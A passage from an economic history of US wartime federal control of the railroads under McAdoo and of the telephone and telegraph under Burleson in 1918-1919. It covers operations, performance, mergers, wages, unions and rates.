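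The same facts support the complaint that the government paid too much. The base years included the freight boom of 1916, and a company that would have earned less in 1918 still got the average. The practical defense of using the average is stronger than the usual constitutional one. To find out what each line would have earned without the takeover, the government would have had to argue a hypothetical case against each of the 185 major systems during a war. The constitutional defense is that the owners were due just compensation and a court might have awarded more. But the Constitution does not require a three-year average, and a court might well have awarded less to a railroad with falling profits.

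Burleson defended the telephone and telegraph terms by comparing them with the railroads'. He calculated that his agreements, including depreciation, gave the companies 93.82 percent of what the railroad formula would have given them. This is a good answer to the charge that he treated them better than the railroads, but it does not show whether the companies' past profits and charges were reasonable, which state regulators had been disputing for years.

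The Federal Communications Commission staff found that Bell's own officers had kept actual control of the system throughout federal operation. They blamed the government's losses on the contract and on how the government had organized control, and found no evidence that it had run the system inefficiently. The staff were investigating Bell when they wrote this and had reason to be suspicious, but some of the complaints date from the period of federal control. In February 1919 an AT&T vice president, Harry Thayer, passed on gossip from Washington that postal officials were hearing objections everywhere to the license fee and to paying a return on "an excessive capitalization".

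The government's loss on Bell depended heavily on the depreciation rate, which regulators were still contesting. The federal contract allowed 5.72 percent, or $60.2 million for the year. In a rate case in Birmingham, Alabama, the local Bell company wanted 5.75 percent and the city argued for slightly less than 4. At 4 percent, the federal charge would have been about $18 million lower, a difference larger than the $13.4 million that AT&T said the government owed it. The city's figure applied to only one local system, however, and may have been too low.

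The Railroad Administration had foreseen that a company might use its contract in this kind of argument, so its standard form barred either side from citing the agreement in any case about the value or purchase of the railroad's property. Burleson's contract with Bell had no such clause. Within three days of its signing, Chipley asked Guernsey for a copy to show the Alabama commission as evidence that the federal government had approved the license fee.

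## How the Railroad Administration ran the trains

While the lawyers argued over the standard return, McAdoo had to get freight moving through the jammed eastern terminals. He relied on the companies' managers, crews and equipment, but the managers now worked for the government, and he had them share track, terminals and cars that the companies had kept for themselves.

### The chain of command

In February 1918 McAdoo set up a headquarters in Washington, with divisions for operation, traffic, labor, finance and other functions. By summer he had split the country into seven regions, each under a regional director. District directors supervised parts of a region. Below them, a federal manager ran each large railroad or group of smaller ones, and general managers ran the minor lines. Terminal managers took charge of all the yards and stations in the busiest rail centers and ports, whichever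 companies owned them.

The regions followed the railroads rather than state borders. McAdoo put the Pennsylvania and Baltimore & Ohio lines east of the Ohio River in one region and their lines west of the river in another, along with all of the New York Central. He wanted fast traffic between Chicago and the East Coast to use the lines farther north, which would leave the tracks around Pittsburgh free for the heavy freight that started there.

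Nearly all the senior operating officials were railroad men. *Railroads and Government* (Dixon, 1922) reports that the federal managers generally came from the operating staffs of the lines they ran. Often a railroad's president became its federal manager, but sometimes McAdoo chose a subordinate who had been less involved in the company's wider affairs and whose loyalty the government trusted more. Hale Holden, president of the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy and one of the five executives on the Railroads' War Board, went on to direct the Central Western region. With so many of the same people in charge, it is hard to credit any improvement in 1918 to better managers.

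The managers who ran the railroads for the government had different incentives than they'd had under private control. McAdoo had made them resign from their companies because, in his words, "no man can serve two masters." Sending freight over a rival's line also no longer cut the owners' income, because the government paid them a guaranteed amount, called the standard return.

McAdoo also presented the reorganization as a way to save money. By his figures, the number of officers earning $5,000 a year or more fell from 2,325 to 2,061, and their total pay fell from $21.3 million to $16.7 million. He sometimes gave the later number of officers as 1,925, which leaves out 136 people in the Washington and regional offices. Dixon, a Princeton economist, was unimpressed because most of the officers who left the operating payroll still drew salaries from their companies, and the claimed saving was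 only about a tenth of 1 percent of operating expenses.

### Clearing the terminals

After a year of running the railroads, McAdoo's staff concluded that, except around Pittsburgh, the main lines could carry everything shippers offered in ordinary weather if receivers unloaded it promptly. Railroads had always accepted freight when the sender was ready, even if the receiver was not. This practice did much more harm during the war. Exporters were usually paid as soon as their goods were on a railroad car, so they had little reason to wait for a ship. Government contractors ordered materials long before they could use them. At one point, the carloads of piling (support posts) on their way to the Hog Island shipyard exceeded what it could accept by more than 5,000.

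A railroad with a full terminal could declare an embargo and refuse more freight bound for it, but the freight then backed up along the connecting lines. The Railroad Administration instead required shippers to get a permit before sending a car, and officials issued one only if the receiver could unload the car without delay. A committee on exports let freight leave the interior only when a ship would be available to take it.

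The government required permits for all army and navy shipments, exports from every coast, and domestic freight to New York, Philadelphia and Baltimore. Dixon thought this system "alone made possible" the handling of war traffic without congestion. Many shippers disliked it because they regarded a permit as an embargo under another name and feared that officials would favor some customers over others.

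The Railroad Administration also had railroads share terminals, to reduce delays from switching cars between companies' tracks. In Chicago, as many as nineteen railroads served a single plant or district, so crews spent a lot of time on this switching. Terminal managers gave the work to as few railroads as possible, but the gains were limited because they could not rebuild yards that rival companies had laid out separately. In the best-known change, McAdoo let Baltimore & Ohio passenger trains into the Pennsylvania's station in Manhattan, so travelers to New York no longer needed a ferry to cross the Hudson.

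Many freight cars were idle because businesses used them for storage. McAdoo shortened the free time for loading and unloading and raised the charge for keeping a car any longer. The country had about 2.4 million freight cars, so saving each one an idle day a month was equivalent to adding 80,000 cars. His staff also continued the War Board's campaign to get shippers to fill each car. They set "sailing days" for small consignments, on which a station collected freight for one destination until it had enough to fill a car. Some shippers complained that they could no longer send goods when they liked.

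### Sharing track and cars

Shippers had a legal right to choose the route their freight took, and a company with a roundabout line had good reason to seek their business. In his first general order, dated 29 December 1917, McAdoo told managers to ignore the shipper's choice when another route was faster or more efficient. One new route, for oil from Casper, Wyoming, to Montana and Washington State, was 880 miles shorter than the old one. In part of the West, managers rerouted 8,999 cars in about sixty days and saved 195 miles on each, or 1.75 million miles in all.

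Sending freight by more direct routes saved little mileage. At 25 miles a day per car, the national fleet covered about 3.6 billion miles in sixty days. Dixon reports that the officials' own estimates put the saving in any one region at a fraction of 1 percent of the total mileage, and he considered even those estimates practically worthless. In the East, the direct lines filled up and managers had to move some of the freight back to longer routes.

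Sharing track was useful where two rivals each had a single line between the same places, because managers could run the two lines as one double-track railroad. The Administration also sent freight cars wherever shippers needed them, regardless of who owned them, and had them repaired in the most convenient shop. According to Financial History, the Administration reallocated 850,000 cars, which helped turn a shortage of 148,000 in November 1917 into a slight surplus a year later. But November 1918 is a poor month for judging what pooling achieved, because the armistice came that month.

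Pooling also scattered the fleet. Normally about half the freight cars were on their owners' lines, but after a year of federal operation just over a quarter were. Eventually many of the coal cars that the eastern railroads needed were in the West, while boxcars needed for western grain were in the East. Dixon also thought that cars far from their owners' shops could not get proper maintenance. Three months before federal operation ended, Hines ordered the cars returned to their owners' lines.

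### Passenger trains, ticket offices and coal

Before the takeover, two rival trains left New York for Chicago at the same hour and arrived together twenty hours later. Every evening, three to five trains left Chicago for St. Paul at about the same time, some of them half empty. The Administration dropped many duplicates, spread the remaining trains through the day and let passengers use one company's ticket on a competing line. It cut about 67 million train-miles a year, a little over a tenth of the national total, which freed locomotives, crews and track for troops and freight. The War Board had already cut about 25 million train-miles a year.

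The railroads ran fewer trains, but travel rose 8 percent in 1918 as war workers changed jobs and families visited soldiers in camp, so the trains were often crowded. By McAdoo's count, the railroads also carried about 4.3 million troops on government orders in the first half of that year.

Once the lines stopped competing, they no longer needed separate ticket offices or salesmen. The Administration replaced 564 ticket offices with 101 joint ones, closed the offices that companies kept in cities their own tracks did not reach, and cut most advertising. McAdoo estimated the saving at $23.6 million a year, about half of it from closing the distant offices. Dixon points out that shippers had relied on those offices for information about rates and missing freight, and that the Administration never found a good substitute.

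Coal was the most urgent freight in the winter of 1918. Mines were short of cars, and New England was short of coal because the government had taken the coastal ships that normally delivered it. A system of coal zones required customers to buy from designated mines, generally closer to them, so that trains did not haul coal past other coalfields. This shortened trips, but some customers had to use an unfamiliar grade of coal. The government ended the zones in February 1919.

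In January 1918 the railroads loaded about 65,000 fewer cars of soft coal than in January 1917. From February to October they loaded more each month than in the same month of 1917, and their total for the first ten months was roughly 37 million tons higher. The zones probably helped, but so did the end of the blizzards and the return of cars stuck in the East. McAdoo reported that by summer mines often received cars faster than they could fill them, so mine labor had come to limit the coal supply more than the railroads did.

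### Standard locomotives and freight cars

Before the war, nearly every large railroad wrote its own specifications for locomotives and cars and changed them from one order to the next. McAdoo cited a report that freight cars came in 2,023 styles. A car that broke down far from home might have to wait while the repair shop telegraphed for a part. The Administration settled on about a dozen freight-car designs and six types of locomotive, each in a light and a heavy version. Their parts were interchangeable, and factories could build them faster.

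In 1918 the Administration ordered 100,000 freight cars and, by Dixon's count, 1,930 locomotives. That was about 4 percent of the existing car fleet and 3 percent of the locomotives. In 1921 a later Director General, James Davis, reported that the government had bought 100,000 cars and 2,000 locomotives for $381 million. His locomotive figure looks rounded. The counts for each design in Burns's enthusiast history, *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*, add up to 1,856 standard locomotives. American builders had also made about 200 locomotives for Russia that they could not deliver after the revolution, and including those would bring the total close to Davis's figure.

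The new equipment came too late to do much for the war effort. The first standard locomotive was ready in July 1918, and manufacturers were not due to start delivering the standard freight cars until September. The army in France was also taking much of their output. Nearly all the freight of 1918 therefore moved in cars and behind locomotives that the companies had designed, so standardization had very little effect on how the railroads performed that year.

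Many railroad engineers thought the standardization policy went too far, because a locomotive rarely left its own railroad and had to suit that line's hills, bridges, fuel and turntables. The case for standard freight cars was stronger because they traveled everywhere, but the companies fought harder over them. The Administration assigned cars to each railroad and charged it wartime prices for them, and the owners expected the cars to lose value when prices fell. They gave in only after the government offered to lend them the whole purchase price. The standard locomotives proved more popular than the complaints suggested. Railroads kept ordering copies after 1920, including more than 1,200 of one type used to move cars around yards.

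### Performance from 1917 to 1919

The clearest improvement was in congestion. When the government took over, 62,247 carloads of freight were stuck in the area north of the Ohio and Potomac rivers and east of Chicago and the Mississippi. Railroads outside the area were holding another 85,863 carloads at its edges because it had no room for them. According to McAdoo's annual report for 1918, this backlog was practically gone by 1 May. The fighting went on for another six months, so the end of the war cannot explain the improvement. Better weather might explain part of it, since the worst winter in railroad history had lasted well into March.

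From 1917 to 1918, total ton-miles of freight rose by only about 1.8 percent, a figure that Burns takes from the economist William Cunningham, although 1917 had itself been a record year. The average carload rose by just under 8 percent. McAdoo claimed larger gains for the spring. In April 1918 the big railroads carried 8.9 percent more ton-miles of freight than in April 1917, and the average carload rose by 14.4 percent, from 25.7 to 29.4 tons. But loads in April 1917 were lighter than the 27-ton average for that year, partly because the War Board launched its campaign for fuller cars that spring, so the April comparison overstates the gain in loading.

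Dixon gives yearly averages for how far a freight car travels and how much it carries, which together determine how much work it does.

| | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per freight car per day | 26.1 | 24.9 | 23.1 |
| Tons per loaded car | 27.0 | 29.1 | 27.8 |

The average car carried more in 1918 than in 1917 but traveled less, partly because of the blizzards in McAdoo's first months. Load multiplied by distance roughly measures the work a car did, if the share of empty running stayed the same. By that measure, the average car did about 3 percent more work in 1918 than in 1917, and about 9 percent less in 1919 than in 1917.

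The drop in 1919 has several possible causes. Seasonally adjusted monthly freight traffic fell from 35.8 billion ton-miles in April 1918 to 31.1 billion in March 1919, so there was less need to fill every car. The public was also less willing to accept wartime restrictions. The Administration brought back passenger trains, ended the sailing days in April and again let shippers choose their routes. Coal and steel strikes disrupted traffic that autumn. But weak demand cannot fully explain the drop, because by February 1920 traffic had climbed to 39.5 billion ton-miles, well above its wartime peak.

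The operating ratio, operating expenses divided by revenue, rose to 81.3 percent in 1918. In 1919 it ranged from 76 percent in August to more than 92 percent in February, and in the last month of federal operation it was nearly 98 percent. The ratio is a poor measure of how well the Railroad Administration ran the trains, because wages, fuel prices and freight rates also changed, and a railroad could move the same freight with fewer trains and still have a worse ratio.

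The Administration may also have kept traffic moving partly by letting the property wear out. Cunningham (1921), in *The Railroads under Government Operation. II*, concluded that spending on upkeep looked adequate when measured in dollars but not in physical units. Dixon similarly found that locomotives were in good condition in 1920, but freight cars were not, and the railroads had laid too few new ties and rails and too little ballast. If they were right, some of the savings in 1918 and 1919 came from postponing repairs.

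### How much credit unified control deserves

Hines, who had helped run the system from the start, gave unified control most of the credit. In his final report, which Dixon quotes, he wrote that it had provided "a war transportation service that could not have been otherwise obtained." He also argued that sharing equipment had let the railroads handle the busy periods of 1919 with little congestion, and that private operation would have cost more. He was defending his own record, but the quick clearance of the eastern lines is good evidence for his claim about wartime service. His claim about equipment is harder to reconcile with the shorter distances that cars traveled in 1919.

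The companies had already made some improvements before the government took over. Their War Board had pooled boxcars and coal shipments, cut passenger trains and persuaded shippers to load cars more heavily, and Dixon calls the later gains in loading a direct result of its work. But the board did not order the eastern railroads to pool all their facilities until 24 November 1917, seven months after their executives had promised to run the lines as one system. In the meantime, each railroad kept handling its own customers' freight where it could. Heavier loading did not require a railroad to give up business to a rival, which may be why the companies achieved it but failed to run the lines as one system.

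Another objection is that the pooling and antitrust laws had prevented the railroad companies from cooperating more, so federal operation gets credit for what was really a change in the law. Dixon agrees that full cooperation would have been legally risky, but doubts that the companies would have managed it even with permission.

The railroads' later conduct supports him. Hines urged the companies to keep the permits, joint terminals and several other methods, and the Transportation Act of 1920 allowed them to pool traffic if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved. They still abandoned most of the joint terminals and, Dixon wrote, showed no desire to go on pooling cars. They kept many of the joint ticket offices, which saved rent. This is only indirect evidence about 1918, because companies might share more willingly in a war than in peacetime.

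Separating these explanations would require comparing two groups of similar railroads over the same months, with the antitrust laws suspended for both, one group run by the government and the other by companies that shared their revenue. No such comparison was possible because McAdoo took over all the major lines at once. He released more than 2,000 small lines in mid-1918, but most were factory sidings, terminal tracks or short branches that depended on the big railroads for their traffic.

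A weaker method would be to follow individual railroads month by month from 1916 to 1920, allowing for the weather, the type of freight and the number of empty cars. If unified control mattered most, the crowded eastern lines should have improved more than the southern and western ones, and by more than the thaw can explain. This comparison is hard to do because railroads measured their operations in different ways until the Administration imposed standard monthly reports in August 1918, after the congestion had cleared. Dixon thought the savings from unified operation were almost impossible to measure, and nobody seems to have made the full comparison since.

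The results after March 1920 come closest to testing private operation under similar pressure. In the first nine months, the companies raised the average load from 28.3 to 30 tons, moved each car about six miles farther a day, and cut the number of loaded cars standing idle from about 103,000 to 21,000. But those comparisons start in late winter, when railroads always do badly, and end in the autumn. The companies were also not entirely on their own, because in an emergency the commission could now order freight cars sent wherever they were needed, regardless of who owned them.

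## How the Post Office ran the telephone and telegraph lines

Burleson let telephone managers keep their company posts while they worked for the government, whereas McAdoo made railroad managers give up theirs before they ran trains for the government. By January 1919, an AT&T vice president was in charge of the country's telephone and telegraph service for the Post Office while still running AT&T's own long-distance lines.

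The Post Office had no staff who could run one telephone network, let alone tens of thousands, so at first Burleson had little choice but to work through the companies' owners, managers and employees. Wilson's proclamation allowed him to do so for as long as he liked.

### From postal officials to company executives

On 23 July 1918, the day after the proclamation, Burleson set up a Wire Control Board with himself as chairman. The other members were John Koons, his first assistant; William Lamar, the Post Office's chief lawyer; and David Lewis, his old ally on public ownership, who had left Congress and was serving on the Tariff Commission. Burleson worked with Koons on organization, with Lewis on operations and with Lamar on finance.

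A week later, Lewis reportedly told visiting state regulators that he expected to use federal buildings in many cities, and that postmasters would eventually manage the local telephone and telegraph service. Hunt Chipley, the Bell lawyer in Atlanta, heard this from a man who had been at the meeting and passed it on to AT&T. This second-hand account fits the Post Office's 1914 report, which had counted post offices as possible sites for switchboards.

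In his order of 1 August, Burleson left all that for later and told the companies to carry on "in the ordinary course of business". Every employee was to report to the same officers as before, on the same terms of employment.

The Wire Control Board soon had too much work, according to the Federal Communications Commission staff. On 13 December Burleson appointed an operating board made up entirely of industry executives, which took over on 1 January 1919. Union Bethell, AT&T's first vice president, was its chairman. F. A. Stevenson also came from AT&T, and G. M. Yorke came from Western Union. A. F. Adams represented the independents, but Postal Telegraph had no seat.

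Bethell picked five department heads to help him run the Bell companies, and all five held the matching jobs at AT&T. AT&T paid their salaries and his. The board met on 6 March at AT&T's headquarters in New York, with one Post Office man attending.

The Post Office supervised the independents much more loosely. Adams had more than 8,000 companies to deal with, so he hired F. B. MacKinnon, vice president of their trade association, at $5,000 a year. MacKinnon kept his association job and worked from its offices. He appointed district supervisors, whose main duty was to relay and explain Burleson's orders. Burleson had already excused cooperative systems from his orders if they took money only from their own members. Purple Motes points out that the usual arguments for a single large system applied most strongly to these tiny networks.

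Bell's executives had few complaints. Kingsbury told Congress in 1919 that Burleson had not interfered in AT&T's operations, and the Federal Communications Commission staff found that Bell got nearly everything important it asked for. The possible exception was Vail's proposal to put all wire communication into one organization.

Leaving company managers in charge created obvious conflicts of interest. In December Burleson asked the operating board to survey every system and recommend changes in methods and personnel, so the executives were judging their own companies. In January Bethell told the Bell companies to keep buying from their usual suppliers. The managers did keep the service running, and replacing them in the middle of a war would have been reckless. But government officials did so little of the managing that the year is poor evidence of how well the government could run a telephone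 system.

### Burleson and Vail

Vail had expected much worse when Burleson called him to Washington on 29 July 1918. Many people thought Vail was about to be fired. He told the two vice presidents traveling with him that he had never felt so helpless, and that the government's men "have taken our property and probably intend to keep it". At the meeting he promised that everyone at AT&T would support the war effort. He left the question of payment to Burleson, saying, "You fix it, and I'll be satisfied."

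Burleson came to see Vail as "a great, unselfish patriot" and his confidential adviser on everything to do with telephones. He had expected someone like "the average railroad president", an autocrat who cared about profits and his own salary. Burleson assured Vail that he did not plan to run the telephones permanently, but by the end of November he was drafting a message urging Congress to buy them.

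Janson and Yoo take these details from Albert Bigelow Paine's sympathetic 1921 biography of Vail, but other records confirm that the two men were close. When Burleson returned the lines in July 1919, he sent Vail a letter of thanks, signed as his "sincere friend". In June 1920 the Republican platform accused the administration of ruining the telephone and telegraph service. According to the newspaper report *Republican Arraignment of Postal Authorities Fall Harmless in Light of Truth*, Burleson replied by quoting Vail, who had recently died.

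Burleson told Paine that Vail had never made a suggestion that was at all selfish. That is hard to believe, since Vail's company drafted its own compensation contract. In an October 1918 letter about rates, Vail also told the presidents of the Bell companies that all communications with the Postmaster General should go through his own office.

The two men got on partly because both thought the country should have a single telephone system. They disagreed mainly about who should own it. Vail even saw the takeover as a chance to find out what one management could do with telephones and telegraphs together, a chance Bell had given up in the Kingsbury Commitment.

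### Merging competing systems

In his order of 1 August, Burleson said he meant to run the wires as a national system. On 7 August he predicted that government control would lead competing telephone systems to merge wherever possible. He let existing negotiations continue and said he had no objection to new ones.

On 15 August he went further and ordered the companies to proceed quickly with any mergers they had already planned. They also had to draw up new plans wherever the public clearly wanted a merger, the terms were fair and the law allowed it. Companies that went on competing had to cooperate when they extended their lines, to avoid duplication. He chose Kingsbury, whose 1913 letter had promised that Bell would stop buying competitors, and George Robinson, president of the independent company Tri-State, to negotiate the mergers for the government. He kept the final approval for himself.

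Janson and Yoo report that Burleson approved 34 mergers of competing telephone operations. He again argued against duplicate systems in his draft message to Congress that November, complaining that in places three or four sets of telephone and telegraph poles ran along the same highway for thousands of miles.

Separate companies could also serve each other's customers by connecting their lines. On 18 November Burleson announced that he would order long-distance companies to connect with any local company that asked and had no long-distance lines of its own, if an investigation found this feasible. This departed from earlier court rulings, which had generally held that a telephone company did not have to serve its rivals, and it could have helped small independents survive. But Burleson doubted that connection was enough. He thought it could work only if each company practically subordinated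 itself to the other while the other was using its lines.

He applied the same thinking to the telegraph, directing in another order of 18 November that all telegraph systems "shall hereafter be operated as one". From 1 December, every telegraph office had to accept any type of message that any of the companies handled, at the prescribed rates. The two big companies affected were Western Union and Postal Telegraph. Clarence Mackay, who ran Postal, did not want to cooperate.

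### The dispute with Clarence Mackay

The quarrel began with the ocean cables. Mackay's Commercial Cable Company and Western Union each ran cables to Europe, and Burleson wanted both systems under one manager. On 4 December he wrote to Mackay, proposing to put Western Union's European cables under Commercial Cable. George Ward, Commercial Cable's vice president, declined the job, according to the newspaper report *Carlton Heads Cable Systems*. Burleson then gave it to Newcomb Carlton, the president of Western Union, and barred Mackay, Ward and their lawyer William Cook from any part in supervising the cables. His order required a manager "in complete accord with the ends desired".

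Charles Evans Hughes, a former Supreme Court justice, argued the appeal in Mackay's lawsuit over the seizure of the cables, and Cook worked on the briefs. In July 1918, Burleson had told a House committee that Hughes was one of the great lawyers who shared his broad view of the president's war powers.

In March 1919 Burleson also removed Mackay, Cook, the company secretary William Deegan and the trustees from the management of Postal Telegraph's land lines, and put Adams, of the operating board, in charge. Janson and Yoo present this as the next step in the dispute over the cables, but Burleson gave different reasons. According to International News Service (1919), he said that Mackay's officers had ignored instructions ever since the Post Office refused the compensation they wanted, and that they had been slow to introduce a new wage schedule and the eight-hour day.

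He also accused them of giving inconsistent figures. The company had sworn to the Interstate Commerce Commission that its net income for 1917 was $117,264, but when claiming compensation it swore to $4,485,593. Mackay's group contained several companies, so the two statements may have covered different parts of it.

Purple Motes argues that Burleson discriminated against Mackay, and notes that he called Mackay's company a "parasite" and handed control of it to commercial rivals. Burleson complained that Postal served profitable business centers and left Western Union to bear the cost of serving everywhere else. He described the difference between the companies fairly, but competing for the best customers was not an offense. The offer to Ward suggests that Burleson did not intend to give the cables to Western Union. If Mackay's officers were holding up a wage order, the government had good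 reason to replace them, since it was now responsible for the lines.

### The censorship charge

Burleson's order in March also faulted the three officers for how they had "conducted themselves before the public", and his department complained that they had tried to "embarrass and discredit" government operation. So he was punishing them partly for criticizing him, or at least for making him look bad.

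Newspapers had reason to worry about Burleson's control of the telegraph, because they got much of their news through it. In July 1918 he had promised that press service would change only for the better. But he had already used wartime laws to keep socialist and antiwar publications out of the mail, so editors were reluctant to trust him.

In the best-known incident, telegraph companies at first refused to transmit a *New York World* article that sharply criticized Burleson. Purple Motes says that critics treated the refusal as proof of government censorship. The refusal shows that government operation could keep criticism of the government off the wires, at least for a while. It is weaker evidence against Burleson himself, since the companies' own managers still ran the telegraph offices and may have acted out of caution, without an order from him.

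The government officially censored the ocean cables, but under a separate system that the Navy had begun by presidential order well before Burleson took possession of the cables. This censorship lasted until 23 July 1919, according to *American Cable Censorship* (1919), a short report in the Colonist, a New Zealand newspaper. Critics could reasonably object that it continued for eight months after the armistice, but it does not show that the Post Office was censoring telegrams within the United States. The *World* incident is weak evidence of widespread censorship.

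### Who brought back the telephone monopoly?

Bell had about half the country's telephones in 1907 and about 80 percent by 1934. Historians have usually attributed this growth to the economics of telephone networks, or to Vail's ambition and weak antitrust enforcement. Janson and Yoo argue that historians have overlooked the government's role, and that Burleson, more than Vail, was a major force behind the return of monopoly. They cite Burleson's merger orders and Bell's purchases of telephones from other companies, which fell sharply after 1912, jumped in 1918 and dropped again after the government returned the lines.

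Larger telephone systems cost more per telephone, which is evidence against natural monopoly, the idea that one company could serve the market more cheaply than two. An operator could reach only about 10,000 lines on a switchboard, so a growing city needed more exchanges and expensive lines between them. In 1916, operating expenses per telephone also rose with the size of the company.

This evidence is less decisive than it looks because it compares companies of different sizes, mostly in different places. Natural monopoly depends on whether one company could serve the same place more cheaply than two. Even if a telephone in Chicago costs more to run than one in a small town, a second set of wires and exchanges in Chicago could still be wasteful.

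Two separate networks also offer a worse service. Suppose a town has 10,000 telephone subscribers. On one network, the number of pairs who can call each other is

10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000

If two unconnected companies have 5,000 subscribers each, the number is

2 × (5,000 × 4,999 ÷ 2) = 24,995,000

So half the possible connections disappear. New subscribers therefore have a reason to join the larger network, which makes it larger still.

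Janson and Yoo reply that most people called only a small circle and could join whichever network their friends used. For other calls, they could often use a telephone in a drugstore or saloon. Nearly all calls were local, so Bell's national size gave it little advantage in a town where an independent was ahead. Bell even lost ground in markets it had entered first.

These are good arguments against the idea that network economics made *Bell* the winner, but much weaker ones against the idea that there was pressure for a single system in each town. Wisconsin had single local systems without a national monopoly. Its chief regulator told Congress in 1919 that the state banned duplicate systems and made companies connect with one another. It had about a thousand independent operators and low costs.

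Bell's strategy helps explain why so many of the surviving systems became part of Bell. Vail had been buying competitors since 1907, long before Burleson had any power over telephones. The war also improved Bell's reputation. John and Laborie (2019), in *‘Circuits of Victory’*, describe how Bell engineers built a telephone and telegraph network in France for the US Army Signal Corps, the army's communications branch. By the end of the war the network had 260 exchanges, and connecting a call took 12 seconds, compared with at least 40 on the prewar French system. John and Laborie think this success helped to discredit government ownership at home. However, some of the praise came from Bell's own publicists, and the army had supervised the work, so private enterprise doesn't deserve all the credit. John and Laborie's argument is also better at explaining why Americans came to accept a private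 monopoly than how Bell acquired one.

Bell's purchases had already jumped in 1917, the year before Burleson took over, which weakens the case against him. As Janson and Yoo acknowledge, the independents pushed for consolidation. Many had run out of new territory and did not want an expensive fight with Bell. In 1915 they set up a committee to explore consolidation, which proposed letting Bell take over competing systems if it gave up as much property as it gained. The Justice Department effectively accepted this in 1917. Independents later asked for the Willis-Graham Act of 1921, which let telephone companies merge without antitrust review, and warned Congress that some of them might otherwise go bankrupt.

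Burleson encouraged mergers, and his orders gave them federal approval when antitrust law might have slowed them down. But 34 mergers were few in an industry with thousands of companies, and his bulletins show that some negotiations had begun before he took control. The annual figures for Bell's purchases also combine the first seven months of 1918, when the companies were still under private control, with the five months that followed. To show that Burleson mattered more than Vail, a historian would need to know how large each of the 34 systems was, when its owners started negotiating and whether they would have sold anyway. Without that evidence, it is more likely that he sped up a consolidation that Bell and many of the independents already wanted.

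## Wages, rates and the cost to the Treasury

Because the government had guaranteed the owners' income, taxpayers made up the difference whenever costs rose faster than rates. For the railroads, the arithmetic was:

*loss = payments to owners − (revenue − running costs)*

The government's payments to railroad owners, mainly the standard return, stayed at roughly $900 million a year. For example, if the railroads took in $5 billion and spent $4.1 billion on running the trains, the government would break even. If a pay raise then added $300 million to running costs, the government would have to charge customers that much more, find savings of the same size, or take the loss.

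### Railroad pay

Railroad workers' pay had fallen behind other workers' before the takeover. According to *Transportation*, a chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, railroad workers were demanding raises and threatening to strike. In January 1918 McAdoo appointed a Railroad Wage Commission, chaired by Secretary of the Interior Franklin Lane, to compare railroad wages with those in other industries.

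The commission based its recommended raises on what each job had paid in December 1915. It recommended 43 percent for the lowest-paid workers and less for those who earned more, down to nothing at $250 a month. Any raise since 1915 counted toward the recommended increase. The commission advised against shorter hours during the war because the railroads would have had to hire replacements from farms and mines.

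On 25 May, McAdoo adopted most of the commission's recommendations in General Order 27, which the United States Railroad Administration reprinted in its bulletin. He backdated the raises to 1 January. Freight brakemen got nearly 40 percent more than in December 1915, while freight engineers, who already earned much more, got about 15 percent. But McAdoo overruled the commission on hours and made eight hours the standard, or "basic", day.

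The eight-hour principle set the point at which overtime began. It did not shorten the working day, and the order did not require a higher rate for overtime. In one of the order's examples, a job that had paid $2.40 for a ten-hour day in 1915 would now pay $2.70 for eight hours and 68 cents for the other two, or $3.38 in all. Both parts work out to about 34 cents an hour, so in this case the eight-hour principle cost no more than a 41 percent raise for a ten-hour day would have.

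In July, McAdoo added to the cost by giving time and a half for overtime to about 500,000 shop workers, who repaired locomotives and cars. Overtime began after eight hours, so a ten-hour day now earned eleven hours' pay. He also raised their hourly rates, again backdating the increase to January. An experienced machinist who made 37½ cents an hour in January got 55 cents under the May order and 68 cents under the July order. His pay for a 216-hour month rose from $81 to $118.80 and then to $146.88.

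*Railwaymen's Wages*, a newspaper report that May, put the cost of the first order at $300 million a year. According to McAdoo, the July order raised shop workers' pay by an average of about 13 cents an hour. If each worked 2,500 hours a year, that added about another $160 million a year before overtime.

General Order 27 also required equal pay for women who did the same class of work as men. From 1 June 1918, it required the same rates for Black firemen, trainmen and switchmen as for white men in the same jobs. Their back pay for January to May included the general raise but not the extra money needed to match white workers. McAdoo told Wilson in September that he had ordered equal pay for all Black railroad workers, but the order named only those three occupations. It did nothing to open better jobs to Black workers, and managers who had hired Black firemen for their lower wages no longer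 had that reason to hire them.

### The railroad unions

McAdoo gave the unions a formal part in settling disputes. In February 1918 he barred managers from discriminating against union members. In March he approved an agreement between his regional directors and the four brotherhoods, the unions of engineers, firemen, conductors and trainmen. It created an eight-member board to settle disputes over how to apply the brotherhoods' contracts. The directors and the brotherhoods each chose four members, so neither side could win a vote alone. If the board could not reach a majority, any four members could send the case to McAdoo.

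A worker's grievance could reach the board only if the national head of his union supported it, which gave workers a good reason to join one. McAdoo later set up a similar board for shop workers. The second board probably mattered more than the first, because the brotherhoods already had agreements with nearly every railroad, while many companies had refused to deal with the shop unions.

From September 1919, Hines signed national agreements with the unions of shop workers, track workers, clerks and others. These set common rules for seniority, overtime and job duties on all the federally operated lines, where the rules had previously varied by company. The July 1918 order had already classified some jobs in fine detail. For example, it classed a drill press operator as a machinist if his press had a boring head and as a helper if it did not.

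Such rules kept managers from giving skilled workers' tasks to lower-paid men, but they could also mean that a small repair took two workers instead of one. That added cost is hard to estimate and does not appear in tables of hourly wages. The companies inherited the rules in March 1920 and complained loudly about them, though they had an interest in overstating the cost.

### The 1918 rate increase

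McAdoo raised rates on 25 May, the same day as wages. In General Order 28, he increased freight rates by an average of 25 percent, set a minimum fare of 3 cents a mile, up from about 2½ cents, and raised commuter fares by 10 percent. Passengers in standard sleeping cars and parlor cars paid another half cent a mile. According to the newspaper report *Railway Rates in the U.S*, this was by far the largest rate increase in railroad history and would bring in an extra $800 million to $900 million over the next year.

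The government could raise rates faster than the companies had been able to. The Morning Oregonian's *General Freight Rate Rise Denied* (1917) reported that the Interstate Commerce Commission refused the railroads a general freight increase in June 1917 because it found them prosperous and their profits growing. The commission made a few concessions, mainly for eastern lines, where costs had risen most. The Federal Control Act let the president put new rates into effect himself, and the commission could review them only afterwards.

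Some customers' charges rose far more than the average. The minimum charge for sending a small package by freight doubled, from 25 to 50 cents. According to *Freight Increase Order Modified*, another newspaper report, McAdoo soon exempted heavy goods such as coal, brick and lumber from a new minimum charge of $15 a carload. He also dropped a plan to cancel rates within a state that conflicted with interstate rates.

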